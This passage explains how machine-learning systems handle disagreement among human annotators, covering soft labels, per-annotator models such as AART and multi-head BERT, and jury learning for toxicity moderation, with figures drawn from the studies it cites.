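A share calculated from a few votes is a rough estimate. If k people vote independently and the true share is s, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is √(s(1 − s)/k). If 60% of all potential annotators would call a comment toxic, the standard error with five annotators is about 0.22. About 32% of five-person panels would have a majority for "not toxic", and 9% would be unanimous one way or the other. Halving the standard error takes four times as many annotators. It is 0.11 with 20 annotators and 0.07 with 51, as in CIFAR-10H.

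Peterson and colleagues paid $1.50 for every 200 labels, or roughly $3,900 for the whole dataset. Their annotators spent under five seconds on each image, but reading a comment or comparing two chatbot responses takes longer. The researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't obviously scale to larger training sets.

With money for 10,000 votes, a developer could label 10,000 comments once, 2,000 comments five times or 200 comments fifty times. There is a good theoretical case for labelling more comments, because the errors in soft labels go in both directions and largely cancel out across many similar comments. Training therefore still moves the model's prediction towards 0.6. In principle, one vote per comment would be enough if the dataset contained enough similar comments.

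When 60% of annotators would call a comment toxic, the majority of a five-person panel votes "toxic" 68% of the time, and the majority of a 51-person panel does so about 93% of the time. A model trained on majority labels would therefore learn a probability further from 0.6 as the developer bought more votes.

The argument for more votes per comment is partly practical. A large network can memorise individual labels, including the noisy ones, before the errors cancel out. A developer with only one vote per comment also can't see which comments are contested. Uma and colleagues cite work by Massimo Poesio and Ron Artstein (2005) on what pronouns refer to, where some ambiguities showed up only with at least five annotations per item.

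The experiments above don't show which method is best. In Uma and colleagues' comparison, soft labels alone did best on datasets with many labels per item, but the datasets also differed in size, task and annotator accuracy. On CIFAR-10H, training on one vote at a time worked about as well as training on the full soft label. But the network saw a new draw from each image's 51 or so votes on every pass, so this result doesn't show that collecting one vote per image is enough.

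Developers don't need to collect the same number of votes on every item. Peterson and colleagues found that about 30% of their images accounted for most of the uncertainty. If they had collected three votes on every image and another 48 only on that 30%, they would have needed about a third as many labels. But it is hard to identify the right 30% from three votes. If one person in five would call a comment toxic, the first three annotators will all agree 52% of the time, and the developer would wrongly treat the comment as uncontested. Small minorities are the most likely to be missed this way.

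For most projects, it probably makes sense to spread training votes over many comments and save large panels for a smaller test set, where the developer needs to know the true share for each comment.

### Who makes up the 40%?

A soft label, like a majority label, does not record who cast each vote, however many votes it combines. Suppose five annotators split 3–2 towards "toxic" on each of 100 comments. The soft labels are identical whether the same two people dissent every time or the dissenters change, so training on them in the same way produces the same model. That model will predict a 60/40 split for the next similar comment, but a developer who wants to know how either of the two regular dissenters would label it needs the annotator-level labels.

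## How can a model learn each annotator's way of labelling?

If five annotators, A to E, split 3–2 on each of 100 comments, annotator-level labels show whether the same two people keep dissenting, but soft labels show only the split. The table compares a dataset in which D and E always dissent with one in which the two dissenters vary at random from comment to comment.

| Comments on which annotators agree | Two camps | Random dissent |
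|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100 | about 40 |
| A and D | 0 | about 40 |
| Average over all ten pairs | 40 | 40 |

Even average agreement is the same in both datasets, so a developer can see the camps only by comparing particular pairs of annotators, such as A with B and A with D.

An annotator model predicts how one particular person would label an item, so it can use this information. Given D's identity, it can predict D's next vote with near certainty in the dataset with camps, and its loss per vote can fall from 0.673, the lowest a soft-label model could reach, almost to zero. In the other dataset, D's identity doesn't help predict D's next vote, so the loss stays at 0.673. Annotator models can therefore help only to the extent that people differ consistently.

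### A loss for a mostly empty table

Annotator-level labels form a table with a row for each text and a column for each annotator, and most cells are usually empty. The Gab Hate Corpus, for example, has 27,665 social media posts and 18 annotators but about three labels per post, so about 83% of its cells are empty.

Let yᵢⱼ be the label that annotator j gave text i. As Xu and Jurgens explain, annotator models generally minimise a loss summed over the pairs of texts and annotators that have a label. With cross-entropy, it is

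loss = Σ −ln p(yᵢⱼ | text i, annotator j)

Blank cells, where an annotator did not label an item, add nothing to the training loss. If the model ignored the annotator j, training would be the same as training on every vote separately. Annotator models differ mainly in how they let j affect the prediction.

### A head for each annotator

Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, gave each annotator a separate output layer, called a head. The language model BERT first turns a post into a vector h of 768 numbers, which all the heads share. For a yes-or-no question, annotator j's head in effect computes

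logitⱼ = wⱼ · h + bⱼ

where the weights wⱼ and the constant bⱼ belong to that annotator alone. A label from annotator j changes j's head and the shared encoder, but not the other heads. To predict a majority label, the developer runs every head and counts the votes.

Sharing the encoder saves a lot of computation. On 80% of the Gab corpus, training a separate model for each of the 18 annotators took 158 minutes. The model with 18 heads took 22 minutes, slightly more than the 20.5 minutes for a model trained on majority labels.

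### A vector for each annotator

Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, kept one output layer for everybody and represented each annotator by a learned vector fⱼ, also of 768 numbers. Their model, AART, adds this vector to the text's vector before the output layer:

logitⱼ = w · (h + fⱼ) + b = (w · h + b) + w · fⱼ

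The part in brackets is the same for all annotators. If the output layer is linear, as the paper seems to describe, each annotator contributes one number, w · fⱼ, which raises or lowers their logit by the same amount on every text. AART could then learn that D is stricter than A, but not that D objects more to slurs and A more to religious insults. If D is more likely than A to flag one comment, D must be more likely to flag all of them. Separate heads can represent that kind of difference, given enough labels to learn it.

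*You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds the annotator's vector earlier, at the encoder's input, so that BERT's layers can combine it with the words. It also multiplies this vector by a weight that depends on both the sentence and the annotator, so the annotator's identity can matter more for some texts than others.

A second kind of vector is built from the annotator's past labels. Each possible label has a learned vector, and the model averages the vectors of the labels that the annotator gave to other examples. For someone who calls 80% of comments toxic, the average is 0.8 times the "toxic" vector plus 0.2 times the "not toxic" vector. The average records how often a person uses each label but not which texts they use it for.

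Deng and colleagues plotted these averages for annotators of tweets about Black Lives Matter, the 2020 election and Covid-19, and found a spectrum that they suggest may reflect political beliefs. But the dataset has only two labels, so every average lies on the straight line between two points, and a spectrum would appear whatever the annotators believed.

### What happens as annotators multiply

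A head needs 769 parameters for each possible label, while an annotator vector needs 768 in total, however many labels there are. For a yes-or-no question, a head therefore needs 1,538. The largest pool in Deng and colleagues' benchmark has 1,481 annotators and five labels, which would require about 5.7 million parameters for heads or 1.1 million for vectors. The benchmark model's sentence-dependent weights add another 1.2 million to the vectors, for a total of 2.3 million. Deng and colleagues put the increase at under 1% of the model's size, but the total from their own formula is about 2% of BERT's 110 million parameters.

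Neither design makes the model much larger. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues expected training thousands of heads to take too much computation, but the shortage of labels from each annotator looks like the harder problem. In MultiDomain Agreement, the collection of tweets above, 819 annotators gave an average of 60 labels each, which is very few for fitting the 1,538 parameters of a head.

### Borrowing from other annotators

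Statisticians deal with sparse data like this through partial pooling. Full pooling treats all annotators as one person, and no pooling learns about each annotator only from that annotator's labels. Partial pooling combines the two, giving a person's own labels more weight as they accumulate. A simple version for the share of comments that someone flags is

estimate = (n × own share + k × average share) / (n + k)

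where n is the number of labels the person gave and k sets how strongly the estimate leans on everyone else.

Suppose annotators flag 20% of comments on average, and k is 20. A newcomer who flags four of their first five comments gets an estimate of 32%, rather than their raw rate of 80%. That is sensible if the four flags were partly luck, but if the newcomer really is that strict, the estimate hides most of the difference between them and the average annotator. Once they have flagged 160 of 200 comments, the estimate rises to about 75%.

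The multi-head model shares one encoder across all annotators but gives each annotator a separate head. AART shares information between annotators in two further ways. It penalises long annotator vectors, which keeps a person's vector near zero, and their predictions near the common ones, unless their labels provide enough evidence to move it. It also adds a contrastive loss, which pulls two annotators' vectors together when they give a text the same label and pushes them apart when they don't. When an annotator has labelled few texts, the model can then also learn about them from people who gave the same labels.

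On a corpus of ironic posts and replies, the contrastive loss raised the average F1 for individual annotators from 56.5 to 59.7 and reduced its standard deviation from 7.9 to 0.9 across ten runs. It made little difference on two other datasets.

Xu and Jurgens conclude that the most successful models use partial pooling, but warn that pooling people by demographic group can hide differences within the group. Clustering like-minded annotators could have a similar effect, since those who disagree with the rest of their cluster may be outvoted again. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues proposed such clusters as a way to limit the number of heads. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) implements this idea and reports better classification than either majority-label training or individual annotator models.

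### Do annotator models predict the majority better?

A developer who wants only a majority label might still train an annotator model, since it learns from every vote. These are F1 scores for predicting the majority label, with the GoEmotions figures averaged over six emotions:

| Dataset | Annotators | Labels per annotator | Trained on majority labels | Head per annotator | Vector per annotator (AART) |
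|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab Hate Corpus | 18 | 4,807 | 57.3 | 59.5 | not tested |
| GoEmotions | 82 | 2,371 | 46.0 | 45.2 | not tested |
| MultiDomain Agreement | 819 | 60 | 78.6 | 79.0 | 79.7 |
| Irony | 74 | 192 | 64.1 | 65.5 | 65.0 |
| Racial bias in toxicity labels | 334 | 35 | 81.1 | 81.4 | 81.0 |

The multi-head model's clearest gain is on the Gab corpus. Its labels differed from the majority-trained model's on 1,945 posts, and it matched the annotators' majority on about two thirds of them. Most of its advantage came from posts that the majority-trained model wrongly flagged as hateful, many of which contained slurs or named social groups.

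On GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments, the multi-head model did worse on four of the six emotions, though the ranges across runs largely overlapped. Annotators applied each emotion to only 1.6% to 4% of comments, so some heads had no positive examples. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues repeated the test with the 53 annotators who had given more than 1,000 labels. This time the multi-head model did better on four emotions, but both models averaged 45.3. On the remaining three datasets, the differences are mostly smaller than the variation between runs. Annotator models seem to predict the majority label about as well as ordinarily trained models do, so the reason to use one has to be that it also predicts something else.

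### Do they predict individuals better?

The averaging method changes whether the multi-head model beats a majority-trained model, which gives all annotators the same prediction. On MultiDomain Agreement, Mokhberian and colleagues found that the multi-head model had the higher F1 when every label counted equally (74.2 versus 72.0) but the lower F1 when every annotator counted equally (61.9 versus 66.8). The same reversal occurred on the other two datasets. A few prolific annotators supply many of the labels and get well-trained heads, while many others give too few labels to train theirs.

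AART did better than the majority-trained model on both measures. With annotators weighted equally, it scored 69.7 against 66.8 on MultiDomain Agreement, 59.7 against 58.6 on irony, and 71.1 against 68.6 on racial bias. The irony gain is about the size of the variation between runs, so it may be noise.

Deng and colleagues tested their vectors on eight datasets. These are the accuracies of BERT's smaller version at predicting individual labels on the five that have more than 50 annotators:

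| Task | Text only | With annotator vector | With average of past labels | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets (MultiDomain Agreement) | 75.1% | 75.7% | 76.7% | 75.8% |
| Emotion | 63.0% | 70.0% | 68.5% | 69.9% |
| Which text is funnier? | 54.3% | 58.2% | 56.7% | 53.9% |
| Does the statement follow? | 40.8% | 44.2% | 44.0% | 44.4% |
| Sentiment | 47.1% | 60.2% | 62.9% | 64.6% |

The gain on sentiment is large, but the text-only model is a weak baseline. Always guessing each annotator's most frequent label, regardless of the text, does better, at 49.5%. Giving the model the average of each annotator's past labels, which contains only label frequencies, produces most of the gain. Much of what the model learned is therefore probably how each annotator uses the five-point scale, rather than how they respond to particular texts. This helps predict their labels but captures little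 of their perspective.

The vectors helped less on the three datasets with only three to six annotators. In detecting pejorative words, the annotator vector lowered accuracy from 67.5% to 65.4%. The gains also disappeared when Deng and colleagues tested the model on people who weren't in the training data. Accuracy with annotator vectors was then slightly below text-only accuracy on four of the large datasets and three points below it on sentiment. This is to be expected, because training never updates the vectors of new annotators.

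### Does the spread of predictions match real disagreement?

A model that predicts each of 18 people's votes also predicts how much they will disagree. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues measured disagreement by the variance of the votes, which is the share voting "hateful" times the share voting "not hateful". It ranges from 0 for a unanimous vote to 0.25 for an even split. On the Gab corpus, the variance of the predicted votes tracked the variance of the annotators' actual votes better than two standard measures of uncertainty in a single prediction did. The predicted variance was also a useful warning of mistakes, because it averaged 0.17 when the model got the majority label wrong and 0.05 when it got it right.

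The match was still moderate. The multi-head model did about as well as a separate network that predicted disagreement directly from the text, which had a correlation of 0.47 with the real variance. A developer who wants to know only which posts are contentious may therefore not need to model the annotators. Mokhberian and colleagues found correlations between 0.14 and 0.54 across their datasets and models, with the lowest on irony. Part of the gap comes from having few votes per post. With three votes, the observed variance can only be 0 or 0.22, so even a perfect model of the wider population would often predict a different value.

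*Disagreement Matters* (Weerasooriya, Ororbia and colleagues, 2023) presents DisCo, a model explicitly trained to predict the spread of labels. The paper defines the truth about an item as all the labels that a population of annotators would give it. A dataset contains a small sample of these labels. DisCo takes a text and an annotator as input and predicts the label this annotator would give, the distribution of labels for the text, and the distribution of labels this annotator gives across all texts. Its training loss combines errors on individual labels with a penalty for mispredicting the text's label distribution.

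DisCo also needs plenty of labels from each person. *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model* (2024) tested it on a three-label dataset with few labels per annotator. DisCo confidently learned a single label for over 75% of the texts and more than one for only about 12%. The original version represents each annotator only by an identifier, so it can learn little about someone who has labelled a handful of items. *LPI-RIT at LeWiDi-2025* (Sawkar, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) added information about the annotators and changed the loss to fit the measures used in a shared task on disagreement.

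### Describing annotators in words

A model can also use a description of the annotator instead of an identifier. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) aimed to predict whether the people a comment targets would find it offensive, since they may be a small minority of annotators. One part of their system identifies the groups a comment may harm. The other uses the comment and a short description of an annotator, including demographics and answers to a survey about online life, to predict that person's rating from 0 to 4. The system then combines the two to predict the ratings of annotators who belong to the targeted group.

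The average error for individual ratings was 0.88 with the text alone, 0.79 with either demographics or survey answers added, and 0.69 with both. The error in predicting the variance among a comment's annotators fell from 1.16 to 0.78, and the error in predicting the average rating by members of the targeted group fell from 0.76 to 0.59. Predicting the targeted group's rating depends on identifying the group correctly. In 100 comments that the researchers checked by hand, the system's answer was exactly right for 58% and at least partly right for 81%.

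Adding annotator identifiers to the full description raised the individual error from 0.69 to 0.74, but this is weak evidence about identifiers in general. The dataset had none, so Fleisig and colleagues assigned one to each unique set of answers, which added no information for a model that already had the answers. They also supplied the identifiers as text, which a language model handles poorly. Gordon and colleagues' jury learning model, which used identifiers and demographics, had an error of 0.61 on the same data.

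Descriptions of annotators let a model make predictions for someone with no past labels, but everyone with the same description gets the same prediction. They can also identify people, since fewer than 9% of the answer sets belonged to more than one annotator. Fleisig and colleagues found that three facts (race, social media use, and whether the person thinks toxic posts are a problem) worked as well as the full demographics, with an error of 0.79, so a developer may be able to collect much less information about each annotator.

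Newer models try to learn which facts about annotators matter. *Learning Who Disagrees* (Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2026) presents DiADEM, which learns a weight for each demographic attribute and directly penalises errors in the predicted variance. It gave race and age the most weight on two datasets, one about chatbot safety and the other about political offence. On the chatbot data, its predicted disagreement correlated with the real disagreement at 0.75. Mokhberian and colleagues report lower correlations, but on other datasets, so the difference alone isn't evidence that DiADEM has a better design.

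### Small adapters on a language model

Another recent design changes the language model itself for each annotator. LoRA, a common way to fine-tune large models cheaply, leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

adjusted weights = W + BA

If W is a 768 × 768 matrix, it has 589,824 parameters, while an adapter whose B has eight columns and whose A has eight rows has 12,288. An adapter changes the encoder's internal calculations, so it can affect how the model interprets a phrase for one annotator, whereas AART adjusts only the finished text vector.

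However, giving each annotator separate adapters for 24 such matrices would take about 295,000 parameters per person, or 437 million for a pool of 1,481, four times the size of BERT. Xu and Jurgens describe a 2025 model by Ignatev and colleagues that avoids storing them all by using a hypernetwork, a network that produces the weights of another, to generate each annotator's adapter. Since all annotators share the hypernetwork, this is partial pooling again, and the adapters can differ only in ways that it has learned to produce. Xu and Jurgens credit the design with better scalability. That doesn't establish that it predicts individual annotators better, and if someone has given only 20 labels, the model still has only those labels as evidence of how that person reads.

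## What is jury learning, and what did its experiments show?

An annotator model can predict how every annotator in a dataset would label a new comment, but a filter still has to keep the comment or remove it. If the developer weights all the predicted labels equally, the result depends on who happened to sign up for the labelling job. *Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) proposes letting the developer choose whose labels count. The developer describes a jury, the system fills it with annotators from the dataset, and their predicted ratings decide the verdict.

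Mitchell Gordon, then a PhD student at Stanford, told VentureBeat that the idea for jury learning came to him and Michael Bernstein while they were training a toxicity classifier on a popular dataset. They simulated collecting the dataset again with other randomly chosen annotators, and this affected roughly 40% of the ground-truth labels. The choice of annotators can matter a lot to a particular community. A forum for LGBTQ+ people, for instance, might care more about how LGBTQ+ annotators read a comment about trans people than about how evenly annotators split over it.

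### From twelve seats to one verdict

The developer first chooses the jury's composition. A jury has twelve seats by default, as in American courts, but can be any size. For each seat, the developer names a particular annotator or describes one using attributes recorded in the dataset, such as "conservative" or "Black LGBTQ+ woman". *Who Decides?* (2022), an account of the work from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, gives the example of a parents' forum whose moderator might want a jury that is half women, with eight parents and a mix of races, religions and levels of education.

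For each new comment, the system then does the following:

1. It predicts the rating that every annotator in the dataset would give, from 0 (not at all toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic).
2. It fills the seats by drawing at random from the annotators who fit each description.
3. It averages the predicted ratings of the twelve jurors.
4. It repeats the draw until it has 100 juries, and takes the median of their averages.

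A median of 1 ("slightly toxic") or more counts as toxic. If the task requires a category instead of a rating, each jury decides by majority vote.

Two juries that fit the same description can reach different verdicts, so taking the median over 100 juries keeps one unusual jury from determining the result. The median also limits the effect of large errors in the model's predictions for a few annotators. It doesn't help when the model is wrong in the same direction about most annotators, because all 100 juries then share the error.

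The interface shows the developer what share of the juries reached each verdict. It also shows where each juror falls among the other members of their group, to guard against the ecological fallacy, which is the mistake of inferring one person's opinion from a group average.

### What moving a seat does

Suppose the model predicts that a comment would get an average rating of 0.6 from group A and 1.6 from group B, and that 74% of the dataset's annotators belong to group A.

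| Jury | Average rating | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own mix, 74% A and 26% B | 0.74 × 0.6 + 0.26 × 1.6 = 0.86 | not toxic |
| Six seats each | (6 × 0.6 + 6 × 1.6) / 12 = 1.10 | toxic |
| Seven A, five B | (7 × 0.6 + 5 × 1.6) / 12 = 1.02 | toxic |
| Eight A, four B | (8 × 0.6 + 4 × 1.6) / 12 = 0.93 | not toxic |

The predictions are the same in every row, and only the weights change. If group k has pₖ of the n seats and a predicted average of sₖ, the jury's rating is

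jury rating = Σ pₖsₖ / n

Averaging a jury's ratings therefore amounts to reweighting the predicted labels with weights the developer has chosen. The median of 100 juries will usually be close to this weighted average, so the random draws do more to show how firm the verdict is than to determine it. For example, if predicted ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 0.8, the averages of twelve-person juries have a standard deviation of about 0.8/√12, or 0.23. About two thirds of the six-six juries would then call the comment toxic.

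The verdict also depends on how the jurors' ratings are combined. Suppose nine jurors would rate a comment 0.3 and three would rate it 4. The average is 1.2, so the comment is classed as toxic. If the same jurors vote on whether it is toxic, they decide that it isn't by nine votes to three. Averaging lets a few strong objections outweigh a large majority who see little toxicity, which may be what a developer wants when a comment attacks a small group.

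Gordon and colleagues also built a search for the "counterfactual jury", the smallest change of seats that would reverse the verdict. It looks for whole numbers of seats pₖ* that minimise

Σ (pₖ − pₖ*)²

while keeping the total at twelve and putting the new average on the other side of the threshold. For the six-six jury above, moving one seat from B to A isn't enough and moving two is, so the search would return the eight-four jury. When there are more groups, squaring the changes favours spreading them out. Taking two seats from one group adds 4 to the sum, while taking one seat from each of two groups adds only 2. If every group's predicted average is above 1, no redistribution of seats among the groups can reverse the verdict.

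The jury's composition can also depend on the comment. In one of Gordon and colleagues' examples, six seats stay fixed and the other six go to women if a comment contains "#metoo" or to Black jurors if it contains "#blm". Few comments contain such hashtags, so the researchers suggest sorting comments by topic automatically. The jury's composition would then depend on how accurately the comments are sorted, much as Fleisig and colleagues' predictions depended on identifying the targeted group correctly.

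### A recommender system for opinions

Predicting how an annotator will rate a comment is like predicting how a Netflix subscriber will rate a film. A typical recommender system relies heavily on other people's ratings of the same film, but a moderation system has no such ratings because each comment it moderates is new. Gordon and colleagues therefore combined a recommender network with a text encoder, so that the model can compare a new comment with similar ones the annotator has already rated.

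The encoder, BERTweet, is a language model trained on English-language tweets, and it turns the comment into a vector. The recommender part is a Deep & Cross Network, a design for large websites whose data are mostly categories. It takes the text vector, a learned vector for the annotator, and learned vectors for the groups the annotator belongs to. Its "cross" layers multiply these inputs together, and its "deep" layers are ordinary neural network layers that can learn other combinations. The network outputs one predicted rating.

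Unlike the simple addition in AART, the multiplication lets an annotator's effect on the prediction vary with the text.

Most annotators in the dataset rated only about 20 comments, which is little evidence about any one person. The group vectors are learned from the ratings of everyone in a group, and the annotator's own vector, which has just 32 numbers, captures how that person differs from their groups. This is a form of partial pooling. Gordon and colleagues trained the whole model for two passes through the data. They then froze the encoder, because models of its type overfit quickly, and trained the other parts for eight more passes.

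### How accurate are the predicted jurors?

The dataset contains 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five of 17,280 annotators. If a rating of 1 or more counts as toxic, annotators disagree with each other 35.9% of the time. That is probably higher than on an ordinary feed. According to *Whose Judgments Count?* (Chen and Lee, 2026), the dataset's creators deliberately included extra comments likely to be toxic, especially ones that divide annotators.

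Gordon and colleagues tested three models on 24,545 ratings of 5,000 comments that weren't used in training. They measured mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and actual ratings.

| What the model uses | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Text only (a standard classifier) | 0.90 |
| Text and the annotator's groups | 0.81 |
| Text, groups and the individual annotator | 0.61 |

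Giving the model an annotator's groups reduced its error by 0.09, and adding the annotator's identity reduced it by a further 0.20. Much of what the model learned was therefore about individuals, which supports filling the jury with individual people rather than group averages.

The model also narrowed the differences in accuracy between groups:

| Annotators | Standard classifier | Jury learning |
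|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Black | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Hispanic | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| White | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Women | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Men | 0.94 | 0.61 |

The standard classifier is a weak baseline, though. In the slightly smaller version of the dataset that Chen and Lee used, the average rating is 0.99. Since no rating can be below 0, a program that gave every comment a 0 would have an average error of 0.99, not much worse than the classifier's 0.90. *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (Jaggi, Murali and colleagues, 2024) reports an error of 0.75 on this dataset from the text alone, using a newer text model. Some of the apparent benefit of modelling annotators may therefore come from the comparison with a poor text-only model.

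Jaggi and colleagues matched jury learning's error of 0.61 without learning a vector for each annotator. They instead gave their model a written description that included the annotator's demographics, survey answers and past ratings. When they tried learned annotator vectors in a different network, the error fell only from 0.81 to about 0.80. Annotator vectors evidently don't guarantee a gain like the one Gordon and colleagues found.

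A jury's verdict should be easier to predict than one person's rating, because errors in predicting different jurors partly cancel out. No comment in the dataset had twelve ratings, so Gordon and colleagues used 550 groups of ten annotators who had rated the same comment. They compared the average of the ten predicted ratings with the average of the ten real ones. The error was 0.27, against 0.41 for the standard classifier.

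If the model's errors about the ten jurors were independent, averaging would have reduced 0.61 to about 0.19. The errors therefore seem to be correlated, as they would be if the model rated the comment too high or too low for all the jurors. These juries were also made up of whoever happened to have rated the comment. Six Black women on a composed jury would share group vectors, so the model's errors about them might be more correlated.

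An independent comparison suggests that jury learning's accuracy depends on having data from the particular juror. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, built their own version and tested it on five datasets. It was often among the second-best methods, but it did much worse on the toxicity dataset that Gordon and colleagues had used. Only 40% of that dataset's annotators appeared in both the training and test data, compared with 85–92% in the other four, and the model gave the same default vector to every annotator it hadn't seen in training. That may explain the poor result, although the researchers also used a different text encoder, so this wasn't an exact replication.

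### The juries that moderators chose

To find out what juries people would choose, Gordon and colleagues recruited 18 moderators of online communities, nearly all on Discord. They described an invented platform, showed each moderator a sample of comments, and asked them to fill twelve jury seats by gender, race and political affiliation. They analysed only 16 of the juries, because two moderators had used "Other" to mean "anyone".

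On average, 74% of the annotators who rated a comment in the dataset were White. Compared with those annotators, the moderators' juries had 2.9 times the proportion of non-White people, or about three quarters of the seats, and 31.5 times the proportion of non-binary people. Thirteen moderators said they aimed for diversity, equal representation or fairness, and ten prioritized groups that the sample comments targeted.

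The form may have encouraged some of this. It listed seven racial categories, so a moderator who spread the seats evenly among them would have produced a jury that was 86% non-White. Moderators might have chosen different juries if they had started with the dataset's existing mix and made changes from there.

Gordon and colleagues then ran the juries on test comments and compared the verdicts with the standard classifier's. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts flipped. Annotators were more divided over the comments whose verdicts flipped, with random pairs disagreeing 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the rest. This is expected, since changing the jury has little effect when everyone would give a comment the same rating. The model was also much better than the standard classifier at predicting the ratings of the kinds of jurors the moderators had chosen, with an error of 0.62 compared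 with 1.05.

But the 13.6% combines the effect of a new jury with that of a new model. Even a jury with the dataset's own mix of annotators would probably disagree with the standard classifier about some comments near the threshold. To isolate the effect of the moderators' choices, the researchers would have needed to use the same model to compare the moderators' juries with a jury that had the dataset's mix. They report only the comparison with the standard classifier.

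The experiment also can't show that the new verdicts were better. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), an analysis of how studies use imperfect labels, treats a jury rule as a way of getting from people's ratings to "toxicity", which nobody can observe directly. Two juries that disagree are in effect defining toxicity differently, and a developer can't tell from a low prediction error which definition suits a community. Asking members of a real community about the decisions would be a better test, but the platform in this experiment was hypothetical and had no members.

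A developer also can't choose jurors who aren't in the data. Gordon and colleagues had to drop an average of 4% of the moderators' juror descriptions because too few annotators fitted them. The dataset's builders had recruited all the annotators in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, so an Indian forum couldn't use this dataset to represent its own members.

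### Who picks the jury, and other objections

Jury learning gives a lot of power to whoever chooses the jury's composition. Gordon and colleagues recommend that organisations publish their juries and offer a public version of the interface where anyone can try a different jury. They compare the debate this might start to a Batson challenge, in which a party to an American court case objects that the other side has removed jurors for an impermissible reason. In one of their scenarios, the owner of a news-sharing site asks community members to test several juries and agree on one. These are only recommendations, and the software would work just as well if one engineer chose the jury in secret.

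A developer could also stack the jury, and Gordon and colleagues concede that a jury of racists would produce a racist model. They present the method as a form of procedural justice, which concerns how a decision is made and doesn't guarantee a fair result. They also argue that the usual approach has an implicit jury of whoever labelled the data, and that choosing the jury explicitly is often better.

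That is a good argument against leaving the choice to chance, but publishing the jury's makeup offers less protection against bad faith. Developers can see how annotators have voted in the past and choose particular people as jurors. Someone could therefore pick six men and six women for their tolerance of abuse and publish a jury that looks balanced. To expose this, the organisation would have to publish information about the individual jurors as well.

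Publishing that information would increase the risk to annotators' privacy. To give seats to gay jurors, a developer needs to know which annotators are gay, and an attacker might match these records to real people. Gordon and colleagues call this an open problem. They suggest warning annotators about the risk and using differential privacy, which adds random noise so that a model reveals little about any one person.

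Even information that seems harmless may reveal annotators' demographics. Jaggi and colleagues tried to predict these from survey answers, such as which forums and social media annotators used. Their model got race right 47% of the time and gender 63% of the time, which they describe as well above chance, though it is far from reliable for any one person.

A platform might also blame its jury for an unpopular decision. Gordon and colleagues answer that organisations remain responsible for the classifiers they deploy. They don't settle when a platform should create a new jury, which comments should go to it, or what should happen when a human moderator disagrees with the verdict, though these rules could matter as much as the jury's composition.

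Finally, the jurors never talk to each other. In a courtroom, one juror may notice something the other eleven missed and persuade them. Gordon and colleagues say they meant the comparison loosely and took only a voting group and a process for selecting it from real juries. Leaving out discussion has some advantages, since groups can talk themselves into more extreme positions, but the verdict is then a forecast of twelve separate first reactions. An annotator who once rated 20 comments could also be simulated on thousands of juries without ever learning about it.

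### Later uses

Gordon and colleagues tested jury learning only on toxicity. Gordon's dissertation, *Human-AI interaction under societal disagreement*, names poster design and medical treatment as other tasks on which groups may disagree irreconcilably. Stanford HAI suggests using juries to identify misinformation, with jurors chosen for their education, the media they follow or their fact-checking experience. Jury learning may suit misinformation less well, because a claim can be false even if a well-chosen jury believes it.

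Some of the same researchers used predictions of individual people's ratings to help people inspect existing systems. People who want to know how often they disagree with a moderation system would normally have to label thousands of its outputs. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) reduced this work with collaborative filtering, a recommender technique that predicts one person's ratings from other people's. According to Stanford HAI, the resulting tool, IndieLabel, lets people without technical training audit Perspective API, a widely used moderation system.

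Other methods also use the word "jury". *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies language models as the judges, rather than predicting what particular people would say. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) is closer to the original idea. It uses the preferences of a changing jury of recruited annotators to decide how to weight a fixed set of reward models.

Chen and Lee returned to the original toxicity dataset to study who benefits when the jury changes. Its annotators had also said whether each comment should be removed, so the study could use real decisions. Chen and Lee repeatedly drew teams of 20 annotators to act as moderators, assigned each comment to one member who had rated it, and followed that person's decision. They calculated how much this lowered the average toxicity of the remaining comments, as rated by different groups.

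When the share of men among the moderators rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction in toxicity for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. Even when the moderators matched the US population, Black users got a smaller reduction than other racial groups, and lesbian, gay and bisexual (LGB) users got a smaller one than everyone else. LGB users caught up only when about 40% of the moderators were LGB. A developer who wants to protect groups equally may therefore need a jury that doesn't match the population. The developer would also have to weigh the interests of people whose comments the moderators remove, which Chen and Lee's measure leaves out.

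Chen and Lee also wanted to test majority votes, but most annotators had never rated the same comments, so they predicted the missing ratings with an annotator model based on jury learning. The model was better than a text-only model at telling removals from non-removals, with an AUC of 0.84 against 0.74 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But on the most toxic comments, the predicted differences between groups were only about half as large as the real ones, and six alternative designs failed to fix this. Chen and Lee then adjusted the predictions to match each group's observed removal rates, which raised the differences to 69–81% of their real size.

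If a jury learning model shrinks the differences between groups in this way, it will understate how much the choice of jury matters. Suppose the model in the earlier example had halved the real gap between groups A and B but got the dataset's overall average of 0.86 right. The groups' real averages would then be 0.34 and 2.34. A jury with eight seats for A and four for B would give the comment an average rating of 1.01, which counts as toxic, but the model predicted 0.93, which doesn't. Gordon and colleagues' model may not have this fault to the same degree, since Chen and Lee used a different model to predict removal decisions. But the error figures for individual jurors can't rule it out, because a model can predict most ratings fairly well and still place every group too close to the overall average.

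## Can a model speak for a dissenter or a group?

In jury learning, Gordon and colleagues fill a seat for "a conservative woman" with one particular annotator. A single voice for each group, like the personas designers invent, would have hidden how much the group's members disagree. Many developers can't select individual annotators this way, because they may know the age and gender of the people their system will serve but have no labels from them. A description of a person can replace those labels only if it predicts what that person would choose.

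### From a group's average to one person's vote

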